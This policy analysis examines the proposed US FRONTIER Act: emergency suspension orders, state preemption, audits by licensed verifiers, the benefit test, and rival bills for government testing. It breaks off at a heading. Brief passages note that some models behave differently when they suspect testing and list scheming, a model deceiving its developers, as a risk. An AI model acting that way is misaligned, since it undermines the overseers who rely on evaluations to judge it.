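The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could stop a whole training run or only one use of a finished model. The process has several steps:

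1. The Secretary consults the Under Secretary and makes a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The Under Secretary need not agree.
2. The developer gets notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The Secretary can skip this if there is no time, but has to explain why in writing.
3. The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. It must describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. It lasts at most 45 days.
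4. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, show the developer all the information behind the order, and prove that adequate evidence supports it.
5. The Secretary can then issue a final order, which requires a written finding with its factual basis. It lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time and no limit on the number of renewals.

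If the Secretary served a provisional order on March 1 and the developer requested a hearing on March 11, the decision would be due by April 10. The provisional order would lapse on April 15, leaving five days to issue a final one. If the Secretary had not decided by April 15, no final order could follow and the restrictions would end. The Secretary could issue a second provisional order only on materially different facts. Under these rules the government bears the consequences of delay, which is sensible when it has already shut down the product.

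Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. The public would see only redacted versions of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

A developer that thought a final order unlawful could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could set the order aside as arbitrary. The order would stay in force during the suit unless the judge suspended it. This ordinary court review is not available under export control law. It would not cover provisional orders either, which a developer could challenge only on constitutional grounds. A model could therefore be offline for 45 days before any judge considered whether the evidence was good enough. The hearing is the main protection during that time, and the officer who conducts it may be someone the Secretary has picked.

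Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford to pay for a while. Its executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty for wilful violations, up to 10 years in prison.

An order would also cover later versions of the model and, unless it provided otherwise, any new model trained in substantial part on the restricted model's output. The developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them therefore could not use distillation to avoid the order. The order would not apply to an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights.

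### The Fable suspension under the bill's rules

LawAI argues that Congress should act soon to replace legally doubtful powers that give the affected company no due process. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could not have sent Anthropic an unexplained letter in June on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It would have had to describe the danger and say what would end the order. Anthropic could have used a hearing to present its evidence that much weaker models reproduced the exploit. That evidence would have mattered because help with a cyber weapon counts toward catastrophic risk only if it is not publicly available.

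But the Fable suspension lasted 18 days. If Anthropic had requested a hearing on the first day, the Secretary could have waited until after the suspension ended to decide, and no court could have reviewed the evidence. For a short shutdown, the bill helps mainly by requiring the government to give reasons.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as the danger that a foreign military would use the model, might still be able to use export controls. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the official's real reason. The clause would not protect models below 10^26 operations, so Commerce could still take ad hoc action against them, though it could not use the new emergency power.

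The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk loosely, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". As in the state laws, a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster is not close. A Secretary who believed that a model might foreseeably help someone build a weapon in two years could argue that this risk was already present. Courts might read "imminent" more strictly. If Congress wants to limit this power to emergencies, it could require that the harm be likely to occur before ordinary procedures could prevent it.

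### Which state laws would give way

Section 9 of the July bill would bar states and cities from adopting or enforcing rules that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still apply general laws, regulate businesses and people that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

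According to Saxena, Trahan's office said the June draft would also have preempted a California law on training data summaries and parts of another on watermarks. Neither law is mainly about catastrophic risk, so Section 9 would probably not preempt either. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, praised the narrower scope in a statement archived by Capitol Releases.

Section 9, however, has no end date, unlike the draft's freeze. People debating the bill have sometimes confused the two. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, criticised the FRONTIER Act on December 1 for a three-year preemption clause, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The clause he described was in the June draft, and his objection applies more strongly to a permanent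 clause.

Section 9 would also leave a gap between state and federal rules. It sets no later start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, while large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework. In the meantime, California could not enforce its own framework rule. Most companies would presumably keep their existing frameworks, but for some months they would have no legal duty to follow them. State attorneys general might also have to wait to enforce the federal rules until the Under Secretary wrote the opt-in procedure, for which the bill sets no deadline. Congress could fix this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect.

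The wording would also invite lawsuits. "New" could mean new since the federal law or additional to it, and under the first meaning California could claim that SB 53 is not new. The bill is just as unclear about whether states could regulate models below 10^26 operations. Section 9 protects developers of AI models of any size, but the bill's definition of catastrophic risk refers only to frontier models. If courts decided that the protection covers all models, a developer of a dangerous smaller model would have no obligations under the federal act, and no state could require it to disclose or report anything about catastrophic risk.

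Section 9 might not preempt a state law that simply banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done, because such a law is not obviously about disclosure, audits or incident reporting. States might therefore be able to forbid a model even though they could not require a report on it.

### One standard or fifty

In November 2025, President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" to replace what he called a patchwork of state regimes (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The industry argues that companies operating nationwide need rules they can follow everywhere. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the December 1 panel that differing state rules burden small businesses most and may lead some services to withdraw from certain states.

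CCIA's chief economist has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Because it covers state AI laws in general, of which states passed 131 in 2025, it is almost no help in estimating the effect of the FRONTIER Act, which would displace three closely related laws that apply to a handful of very large companies.

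The differences between current state laws are a small burden for those companies, which can satisfy California's 15-day deadline by meeting the 72-hour deadline of New York and Illinois. Schruers's example of a real conflict came from online safety, where some laws require age checks but restrict the personal data that companies would use for them. The argument about a patchwork is stronger when applied to future laws. Fiefia plans to reintroduce a frontier AI bill in Utah, New York's new office can write more reporting rules, and each additional state could add its own definitions and forms.

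State officials reply that Congress has passed nothing and that their laws gave it a model to copy. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter in June opposing the draft's freeze. They warned that technology companies would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court. That warning is plausible because Section 9 is loosely worded. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling".

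In its July form the bill is stricter than the state laws on most points, so states would lose little protection at first, except during the months before the federal duties began. But they would lose the power to respond when the federal rules fell behind. This loss matters more because the Under Secretary cannot lower the compute threshold. A permanent federal ceiling on state rules would be easier to defend if the regulator could both raise and lower the threshold.

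Whistleblower protection is the main exception. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, another LessWrong post, points out that an employee could report an incident through the public channel, but that nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing them afterwards. The June draft had protected workers across the industry. California's and Illinois's protections would probably survive Section 9, because it concerns disclosures by developers, not by their staff. An engineer in Texas or New York would have no equivalent protection under these acts.

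### The November floor

Trahan's revision would replace Section 9's ban with what her summary calls "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal act but keep those that protect the public better. This answers Carson's objection directly. It also gives the industry much less than the ban would, because companies would still have to comply with stricter state laws.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who decides whether a state law is more protective. The outcome may depend on whether a court compares whole statutes or single provisions. California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report an incident, which is weaker than the federal 72 hours, and it defines incidents more narrowly. But it also has an anonymous reporting channel for employees, which has no federal counterpart.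 A court comparing whole statutes might strike down all of SB 53, including its useful parts, or keep all of it and leave companies with two deadlines for the same incident. A court comparing single provisions would remove the deadline and keep the channel.

At the December panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argued that Congress should instead match the strongest protections that any state has adopted and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts between state and federal rules. States would then have less reason to add their own requirements, and companies would get something close to a common standard without a ban. This approach would work only as long as Congress kept the federal law up to date.

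## Mandatory audits under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act leaves much of the work of detecting dangers to private reviewers hired by the developers, and the Commerce Secretary could use the bill's emergency power only after someone had detected a danger. Every large developer would need a yearly compliance audit. Very large developers would also need a continuing adequacy assessment, which none of the three state laws requires. Only an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, could make that assessment.

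### What each review checks

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| Main question | Does the developer follow its framework? | Do its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards control catastrophic risk well enough? |
| Reviewer | Any competent outside party | A licensed IVO |
| How often | Yearly | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
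| Earliest start | One year after enactment | One year after Commerce licenses the first IVO with room for a client |

The compliance audit provisions follow the Illinois act almost word for word, including the rules on the auditor's independence and access to unredacted files. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, and where and why the developer departed from it.

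Auditors would have to follow generally accepted auditing methods, but none yet exist for frontier AI. The Under Secretary could write detailed standards for IVOs but has no express power to write them for compliance auditors. The bill is also unclear about who sees the full audit report. One clause gives the Under Secretary a redacted copy on request, while another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact. AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, welcomed the bill but asked the sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions, according to *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office.

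Under the June draft, a single licensed IVO would have done both jobs, according to the summary from Jay Obernolte's office. Splitting them spares smaller companies the heavier review. But very large developers would pay for some of the work twice, because the IVO must also determine whether the developer conforms to its framework.

The idea of an IVO comes from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI. Under the July bill, an IVO must assess the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. It may ask for access to the company's systems, which would let it test models, but it must run its own tests only if the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for assessments call for them. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed by a Fathom staff member, describes verification under the June draft as "an independent crash test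 of the products themselves," which is more than the July bill itself requires.

Frontier developers in the lowest tier would need neither review. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that AVERI supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers.

### From access to a finding

The House text of the FRONTIER Act entitles an IVO to timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. A developer may impose only narrowly tailored security rules, and the IVO must describe in its report any material limit on its access. A compliance auditor has less protection, since the developer may forbid it to take notes or make copies.

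The IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot withhold a critical one. If a critical report arrived on June 1, the developer would have until June 15 to say how it would address the problems. The IVO would then have a week to give its opinion on whether that response was enough. By July 1 the developer would have to send the opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the original report. If the IVO concluded between regular reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report the change.

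None of this has to happen before a release, so a developer could put out a new model in July and learn in December that its safeguards were inadequate.

The bill is also vague about what a developer must do after a bad report. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, criticised the June draft because a company could hire an auditor, open its files and then do nothing meaningful about the auditor's recommendations. The July bill only partly fixes this. The developer must respond to the recommendations, and the IVO must judge the response, but the daily fines apply to failures such as refusing access or not filing the response. A developer that replied that it would take no action would still have met the filing requirement. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might supply the missing duty. However, that phrase appears in a list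 of rules about IVOs, and Bullock warned that courts have become sceptical of agencies that read such grants of power broadly. A sentence requiring developers to fix serious deficiencies by a set date would be safer.

An IVO must refer a model to the Commerce Secretary if it determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and fails the bill's benchmark for acceptable safeguards, which weighs risks against benefits. It must do so as soon as practicable and within 72 hours, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. The summary from Lori Trahan's office omits the benchmark and says the duty applies whenever an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, an IVO would have no duty to refer such a model if its expected benefits outweighed the risk. The Secretary could still suspend the model, since an emergency order does not depend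 on the benchmark, but might not hear of the danger in time. The sponsors could fix this by making the bill match their summary.

### Licences, fees and lawsuits

To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan. The plan must explain how the applicant will measure risk, prescribe corrections, check that developers make them, and keep its methods up to date. It must also state the technical qualifications of the applicant's staff. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate, and can take advice from expert panels on particular risks.

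Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees this as the bill's main strength, because Congress would license people to judge safeguards instead of fixing technical standards in a statute. But to reject a bad plan, officials in the licensing office must understand the subject about as well as the applicant, and the bill gives them no money for this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the June draft would at least have let the government pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

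The developer would choose its IVO and, by implication, pay it. The bill's text sets weaker conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs than for compliance auditors, because Congress would leave most of them to the Under Secretary. The bill requires rules on reporting an IVO's income sources and on checking its staff and leaders for industry ties. It does not itself forbid an IVO from selling consulting services to a developer it assesses or from accepting a fee that depends on the result. It also does not stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one.

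The main check on a lenient IVO is the loss of its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if, among other things, the IVO departs materially from its plan, loses its independence, uses obsolete methods, or approves models whose safeguards prove inadequate. In the last case, an IVO can keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This defence encourages IVOs to list every conceivable deficiency, which can make the important ones hard to find.

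Revocation also works poorly against mistakes about rare events. Suppose an IVO keeps approving models in the belief that each has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster, when the true figure is 5%. After ten such approvals, there is still about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that nothing has gone wrong, in which case the IVO's record looks perfect. The government would then have to find the error by examining the IVO's work. The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a finding, but it does not require any such checks.

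A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury from wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill also forbids an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting its findings, but the fines in the same section apply only to developers.

Immunity on this scale is hard to reconcile with the claim by Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, that verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes". The practical argument for some immunity is that no insurer would readily cover a 20-person firm against a trillion-dollar claim, and few firms might apply without protection. Something similar happened in July 2010, when Congress exposed credit rating agencies to more liability for ratings in sales documents. The agencies refused to let issuers quote their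 ratings, new sales of bonds backed by loans stalled, and regulators waived the rule within days. Congress could have capped an IVO's damages at a multiple of its fees, so that the IVO still risked losing money.

### The benefit test

The benchmark that IVOs would apply has the unwieldy name "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A model meets it if its safeguards are good enough for its anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Take a model that will bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm:

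expected loss = 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

The benefits are ten times the expected loss, so the model passes. It would still pass with a 9% chance of disaster, since the expected loss reaches $100 billion only at 10%.

One such gamble might look acceptable, but the bill would allow any number of them. If companies released 20 models that had passed their assessments, each with an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18%. With 69 such models, it would be about 50%.

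The test also lets developers skip safeguards that are worth more than they cost. Suppose the developer could cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1% by spending $1 billion on better safeguards. The expected loss would fall by $9 billion, nine times what the safeguards cost. But the model passes without them, so the IVO could not insist on them under the benchmark. A sensible cost-benefit rule would compare the benefit of each further safeguard with its cost, as well as the benefits of the whole model with its harms.

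The bill requires an IVO to take probability and magnitude "into consideration", which need not mean multiplying them. An IVO could give a very large disaster more weight than its expected harm, as people do when they buy insurance. Two honest IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer could hire the one whose method suited the developer.

The inputs are a bigger problem than the formula. The bill does not specify whether to measure a model's benefits against having no such model or against what existing products already provide. A company could fairly claim $100 billion in benefits under the first comparison. But if a rival's product already provides $95 billion of them, the new model adds only $5 billion under the second, which is less than the expected loss of $10 billion, so it fails the test.

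The numbers are not useful for the worst outcomes. American transport regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that value, the deaths of all eight billion people would cost roughly $100 quadrillion, and a model with $100 billion in benefits would fail if it had more than about a one-in-a-million chance of causing them. No assessor could tell a one-in-a-million chance from one in a thousand. Even for an ordinary failure that can be provoked safely, testers would need about three million independent trials under realistic conditions, with no failures, to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million. The benchmark is therefore very lax for a disaster costing $1 trillion and impossibly strict for extinction, and in practice the result would depend on which disasters the assessor chose to quantify.

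Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that companies would end up doing their own cost-benefit analysis. The IVO would formally make the judgement, but most of the figures for benefits would come from the developer's forecasts of sales and uses, which an outside safety expert would find hard to dispute.

There is a fair case for counting a model's benefits as well as its risks. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, and a rule based only on risk might keep it from both. But other industries set a ceiling on risk alone. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and a manufacturer cannot justify a higher rate by arguing that its aircraft is useful. AI developers cannot yet demonstrate such a rate for anything, so a numerical ceiling would not work well either.

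*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), ARI's alternative blueprint, would have the regulator set minimum safety standards instead. The standards would draw on industry practice, government analysis and independent research, and could never be lowered. Assessors can check concrete standards, such as how well a company must protect its model weights or how often its filters must stop a known attack, without estimating a model's value to the economy. But the regulator would have to choose the right standards, which is the judgement the FRONTIER Act gives to the IVO. Setting minimum standards for every very large developer and adding the IVO's wider judgement seems better than either approach alone.

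### What happened when plants paid their auditors

An IVO's judgement is worth something only if the IVO is free to give an unwelcome one. The best evidence on paid auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. There, certain polluting plants had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The state certified the auditors, who could lose their certification for false reports, much as an IVO could lose its licence.

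The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They took 473 plants and picked about half at random for the new system. It made four changes:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
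- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee
- independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards
- in the second year, part of the auditor's pay depended on how accurate the readings were

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney gas, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just under the limit.

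Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them. They knew how to measure pollution, so the false readings came from their incentives.

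The trial does not show which of the four changes produced the effect, because each treated plant got all four. Pollution is also much easier to check than AI safety. An engineer can settle whether a reading was accurate by measuring the same chimney again within weeks, whereas two competent teams might disagree in good faith about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Paying IVOs for accuracy would therefore be difficult. Random assignment and a fixed fee from a common fund don't depend on precise measurement, and they are easier to copy.

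Credit ratings are a cautionary example closer to the FRONTIER Act, because in both cases the reviewer gives an expert opinion about a rare event. Banks that sold bonds backed by home loans chose and paid the agencies that rated the bonds, and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) officially recognized the agencies. In 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a government inquiry, found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Flawed models and a national fall in house prices contributed, so the way the agencies were paid does not fully explain the downgrades. But the agencies had little reason to look for flaws in models that brought in business.

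### Who should choose the verifier

Fathom argues for a competitive market of verifiers whose licences the government can revoke. In Gujarat, auditors held revocable certificates and competed for the plants' business, but a plant had no reason to prefer an accurate auditor to a lenient one. Bullock likewise expects auditors in Illinois to compete over who gives their customers the least trouble. He thought federal rules on conflicts, licensing and minimum standards could prevent this. His argument holds for IVOs if Commerce writes strict rules. But the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit has no licensing or special rulemaking behind it, so it would have the weakness he sees in Illinois.

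The July bill lets the developer choose its IVO. Congress could instead have the Under Secretary assign one from the licensed list, charge developers a fixed fee based on their size, and bar either side from ending the contract early without approval. The IVO would then depend on the government for its next job, and an administration in a feud with a company could assign it a hostile assessor. Anthropic would have reason to worry about this after the Fable suspension. Choosing the IVO at random would prevent both this and shopping for a lenient one, but it would make little difference until there are at least three or four qualified IVOs.

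Congress has considered taking away bond issuers' choice of rating agency. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain bonds. The final law replaced the mandate with a study, and the SEC never set up the system. An industry that pays for its reviews will probably resist losing the choice of reviewer.

Without assigning IVOs to developers, the Under Secretary could still use the power to order extra assessments to check the IVOs' work, as the researchers in Gujarat did with repeat measurements. Every year, a second IVO, picked at random, would redo part of one developer's assessment. Even an IVO chosen by the developer would have more reason to be careful if it knew its work might be checked this way.

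Trahan's November revision would also have auditors examine recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues. An auditor would have to study a company's daily research in detail, including which training decisions its AI systems made, who reviewed them, and whether anyone could have stopped the work. An annual visit would be a poor way to do this, since a lot can change in a few months when AI systems do much of the research. Representative Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own testing and auditing bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

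### Outside reviews of AI companies so far

Frontier developers have already invited outsiders to review parts of their work. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's written reasoning and answered questions about its training. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through the kinds of autonomous behaviour it had examined. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text.

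In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its own models might sabotage its work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed some of the reasoning. The review was closer to an adequacy assessment because METR examined Anthropic's whole safety argument about sabotage instead of just testing a model. But it covered only that risk, and Anthropic had volunteered for it.

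METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it uses free access to their models. Its example shows that outside reviewers can disagree with a developer in public, but it is much weaker evidence of how a commercial IVO that needs the developer to renew its contract would act.

AVERI argues that even the best current assessments lack an auditor who draws extensively on non-public information, which is normal in other industries. It has proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The first is a time-limited audit of particular systems with limited access, roughly what the best outside reviews achieve now. Higher levels require more access and more continuous work. The fourth is continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. AVERI has compared it to the assurance that countries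 would want before relying on a treaty.

An IVO with continuing access to unredacted records would be well above the first level. It would not reach the fourth, because it sees only what it requests and relies on the developer to provide it. A company that kept a dangerous internal project off its books might pass several assessments. The bill punishes material misrepresentations in a developer's response to an assessment, which deters lying but does not help an IVO detect it. An IVO could detect some hidden projects by comparing the company's account with its chip-hours and electricity use, which an official could also use to check a compute figure.

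Publishing a level would also help the public judge how far to rely on a favourable report. Under the bill, thorough and shallow reviews would both appear as assessments by a licensed IVO, and readers would have to tell them apart by the description of methods.

### Cost and the supply of auditors

There seems to be no official estimate of what the bill's audits would cost. AVERI's budget gives a rough idea of what specialists cost. When AVERI launched in January 2026, Fortune reported that it was seeking $13 million to pay for 14 staff for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year including overheads.

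At that rate, an IVO team of 20 people working all year for one developer would cost $9.3 million. A company enters the very large tier when it averages $3.33 billion a year in AI spending, so the assessment would add at most about 0.3% to its AI spending. A compliance audit by six people over four months would cost about $930,000, also roughly 0.3% of the minimum AI spending for its tier. If the true costs were three times as high, each would still be below 1% of that spending.

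A $930,000 audit would take more than 5% of revenue at a startup with sales of $17 million a year, the minimum for a large developer. But the bill covers that startup only if it also spends at least $333 million a year on AI, and its investors can afford the audit. The $930,000 excludes the developer's own staff time, the computing power for tests, and any delay to a product. For the richest companies, a week's delay could cost far more than the audit, which is one reason the bill does not make them wait for an assessment before a release.

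Qualified assessors are harder to find than the money to pay them. If eight companies qualified as very large and each needed 20 assessors, IVOs would have to employ 160 specialists, more than four times as many as the European AI Office had for evaluating models when its powers took effect. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers, which can pay more than $460,000, and the independence rules would presumably exclude anyone who still held a developer's shares. The bill lets an IVO subcontract specialised work, though the IVO remains responsible for it. This would help with subjects such as biological weapons, where a few experts could serve several clients.

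Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that a market in AI assurance will take years to set up. The bill allows for delay by requiring very large developers to hire an IVO only from a year after Commerce licenses the first one with capacity. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due on August 28, and a first licence in January 2028 would start the duty in January 2029. The bill sets no deadline for the first licence, so an Under Secretary who never issued one could postpone the duty indefinitely. But licensing a single IVO with room for one client would start the one-year period for every very large developer, and the others might then have nobody to hire. Congress could solve both problems by setting a fixed start date and allowing an extension only for a company that could show no IVO had room for it.

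The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out, and how independent they are of the industry. Its first report would be due a year after enactment, by March 2028 in this example, before any developer had to hire an IVO. Later reports would be more useful because they could show Congress, for example, that two IVOs held the whole market or that one earned most of its income from a single developer. The bill does not require the GAO to test whether the assessments are accurate, the kind of test that exposed the auditors in Gujarat.

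### OpenAI's support and the remaining objections

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the bill's requirement for independent audits at a roundtable with lawmakers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. OpenAI has not endorsed the whole bill. In June, it had published its own blueprint for a federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined provision by provision.

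The endorsement carries some weight because OpenAI would be among the first companies to face an adequacy assessment. But OpenAI gives up less by endorsing the requirement than it might seem, because it already invites outside evaluators, will need a compliance audit in Illinois from 2028, and would gain from a rule that put the same expense on rivals that have neither kind of review. It is less clear whether OpenAI would support an IVO that it could not choose or dismiss.

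The risk to developers' secrets is a more serious objection than cost. An IVO's staff would know the weaknesses in several competing companies' safeguards, along with their unreleased models and research plans. A spy would learn more from one IVO than from most engineers at a single developer. The bill allows on-site review and confidentiality rules, and exempts assessment reports held by the Under Secretary from freedom of information requests. These measures reduce the risk of leaks through documents, but do little to stop assessors from revealing what they remember. Licensing could help if the Under Secretary required IVOs to meet security standards as strict as the developers' own.

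Representative Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. An IVO without clearances could not judge a model against classified knowledge of how a foreign military builds weapons or breaks into networks. It could still judge whether a company controls its internal models or protects its weights, which a government test of a finished model might not cover. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment welcomed the bill partly because it would let outsiders see how laboratories use their own models internally. *Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, considers both CAISI and IVOs as possible reviewers and concludes that either would depend on a properly funded CAISI. The July bill gives CAISI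 no role.

Critics also worry about false assurance. A company might use a favourable IVO report to persuade customers, courts and officials that its model is safe, and they might become less cautious than the evidence justifies, as investors did with top-rated mortgage bonds. The risk is greater because some models behave differently when they are tested. In 2025, outside testers found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, and good behaviour in such a test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Nat Purser of AVERI told AP that oversight is becoming harder as models grow more powerful.

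Under the state laws, companies instead assess their own safeguards, which may also give the public false assurance. An outside review is worth having if it finds problems that self-assessment misses and if readers can see its limits. The bill helps readers see those limits by requiring IVOs to describe what they could not examine. Whether IVOs find the missed problems depends mostly on who hires them. In Gujarat, the regulator was worse off than it would have been with no particulate audits, because it held signed reports that nearly every plant complied.

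## Bills requiring government tests before release

Congress could have government specialists test models instead of licensing private reviewers, as two bills propose. Senators Josh Hawley (R-MO) and Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to take part in tests run by the Energy Department, but would let them release a model that did badly. Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) and Mike Lawler (R-NY) introduced the American AI Security Act in November 2026. It would generally require developers to follow the recommendations of the National Security Agency (NSA) before release, but only if the NSA finished its review in time.

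### What the Senate bill requires

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers any AI system that took more than 10^26 operations to train, regardless of the developer's revenue or spending. Its duties apply to anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use, and they begin when a developer takes steps to start a training run. A startup that substantially modified another company's open-weight model would also have these duties, but the bill does not define "substantially". The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a law approving it.

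The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the testing programme. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the programme needed on request. That could include a model's code, weights and training data, the software that runs it, and details of its design and training. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would receive reports about a model without getting access to it.

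A developer that refused could not lawfully deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. Under the FRONTIER Act, $1 million a day is the most a court could impose for an ordinary violation. The minimum is harsh on small developers, because a startup that handed over its files 30 days late would owe at least $30 million, whatever the reason.

The ban on deployment applies to developers that do not take part, and a model that fails its tests can still go on sale. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks but would have no duty to act on it. The bill's text does not clearly require the tests to finish before release. It sets no deadline for them and does not define what taking part involves. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill as forcing developers to submit models for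 testing before they reach the market, which is probably what the sponsors want.

The tests would measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", a much wider category than catastrophic risk. These incidents include threats to critical infrastructure and scheming, in which a model deceives the people who built or run it. They also include the erosion of civil liberties and healthy labour markets, which no laboratory test could measure. Loss of control is defined so broadly that it would include a chatbot replying in English when its user had asked for French. The department would have to narrow these categories before it could report anything useful.

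The bill would also require the Secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent regulation within 360 days of enactment. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. It would also have to propose automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest any new agency or funding that permanent oversight would need. If the programme took its full 90 days to start, the plan would be based on at most 270 days of testing. The Secretary would update the plan every year. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation, and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

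### What the House bill requires

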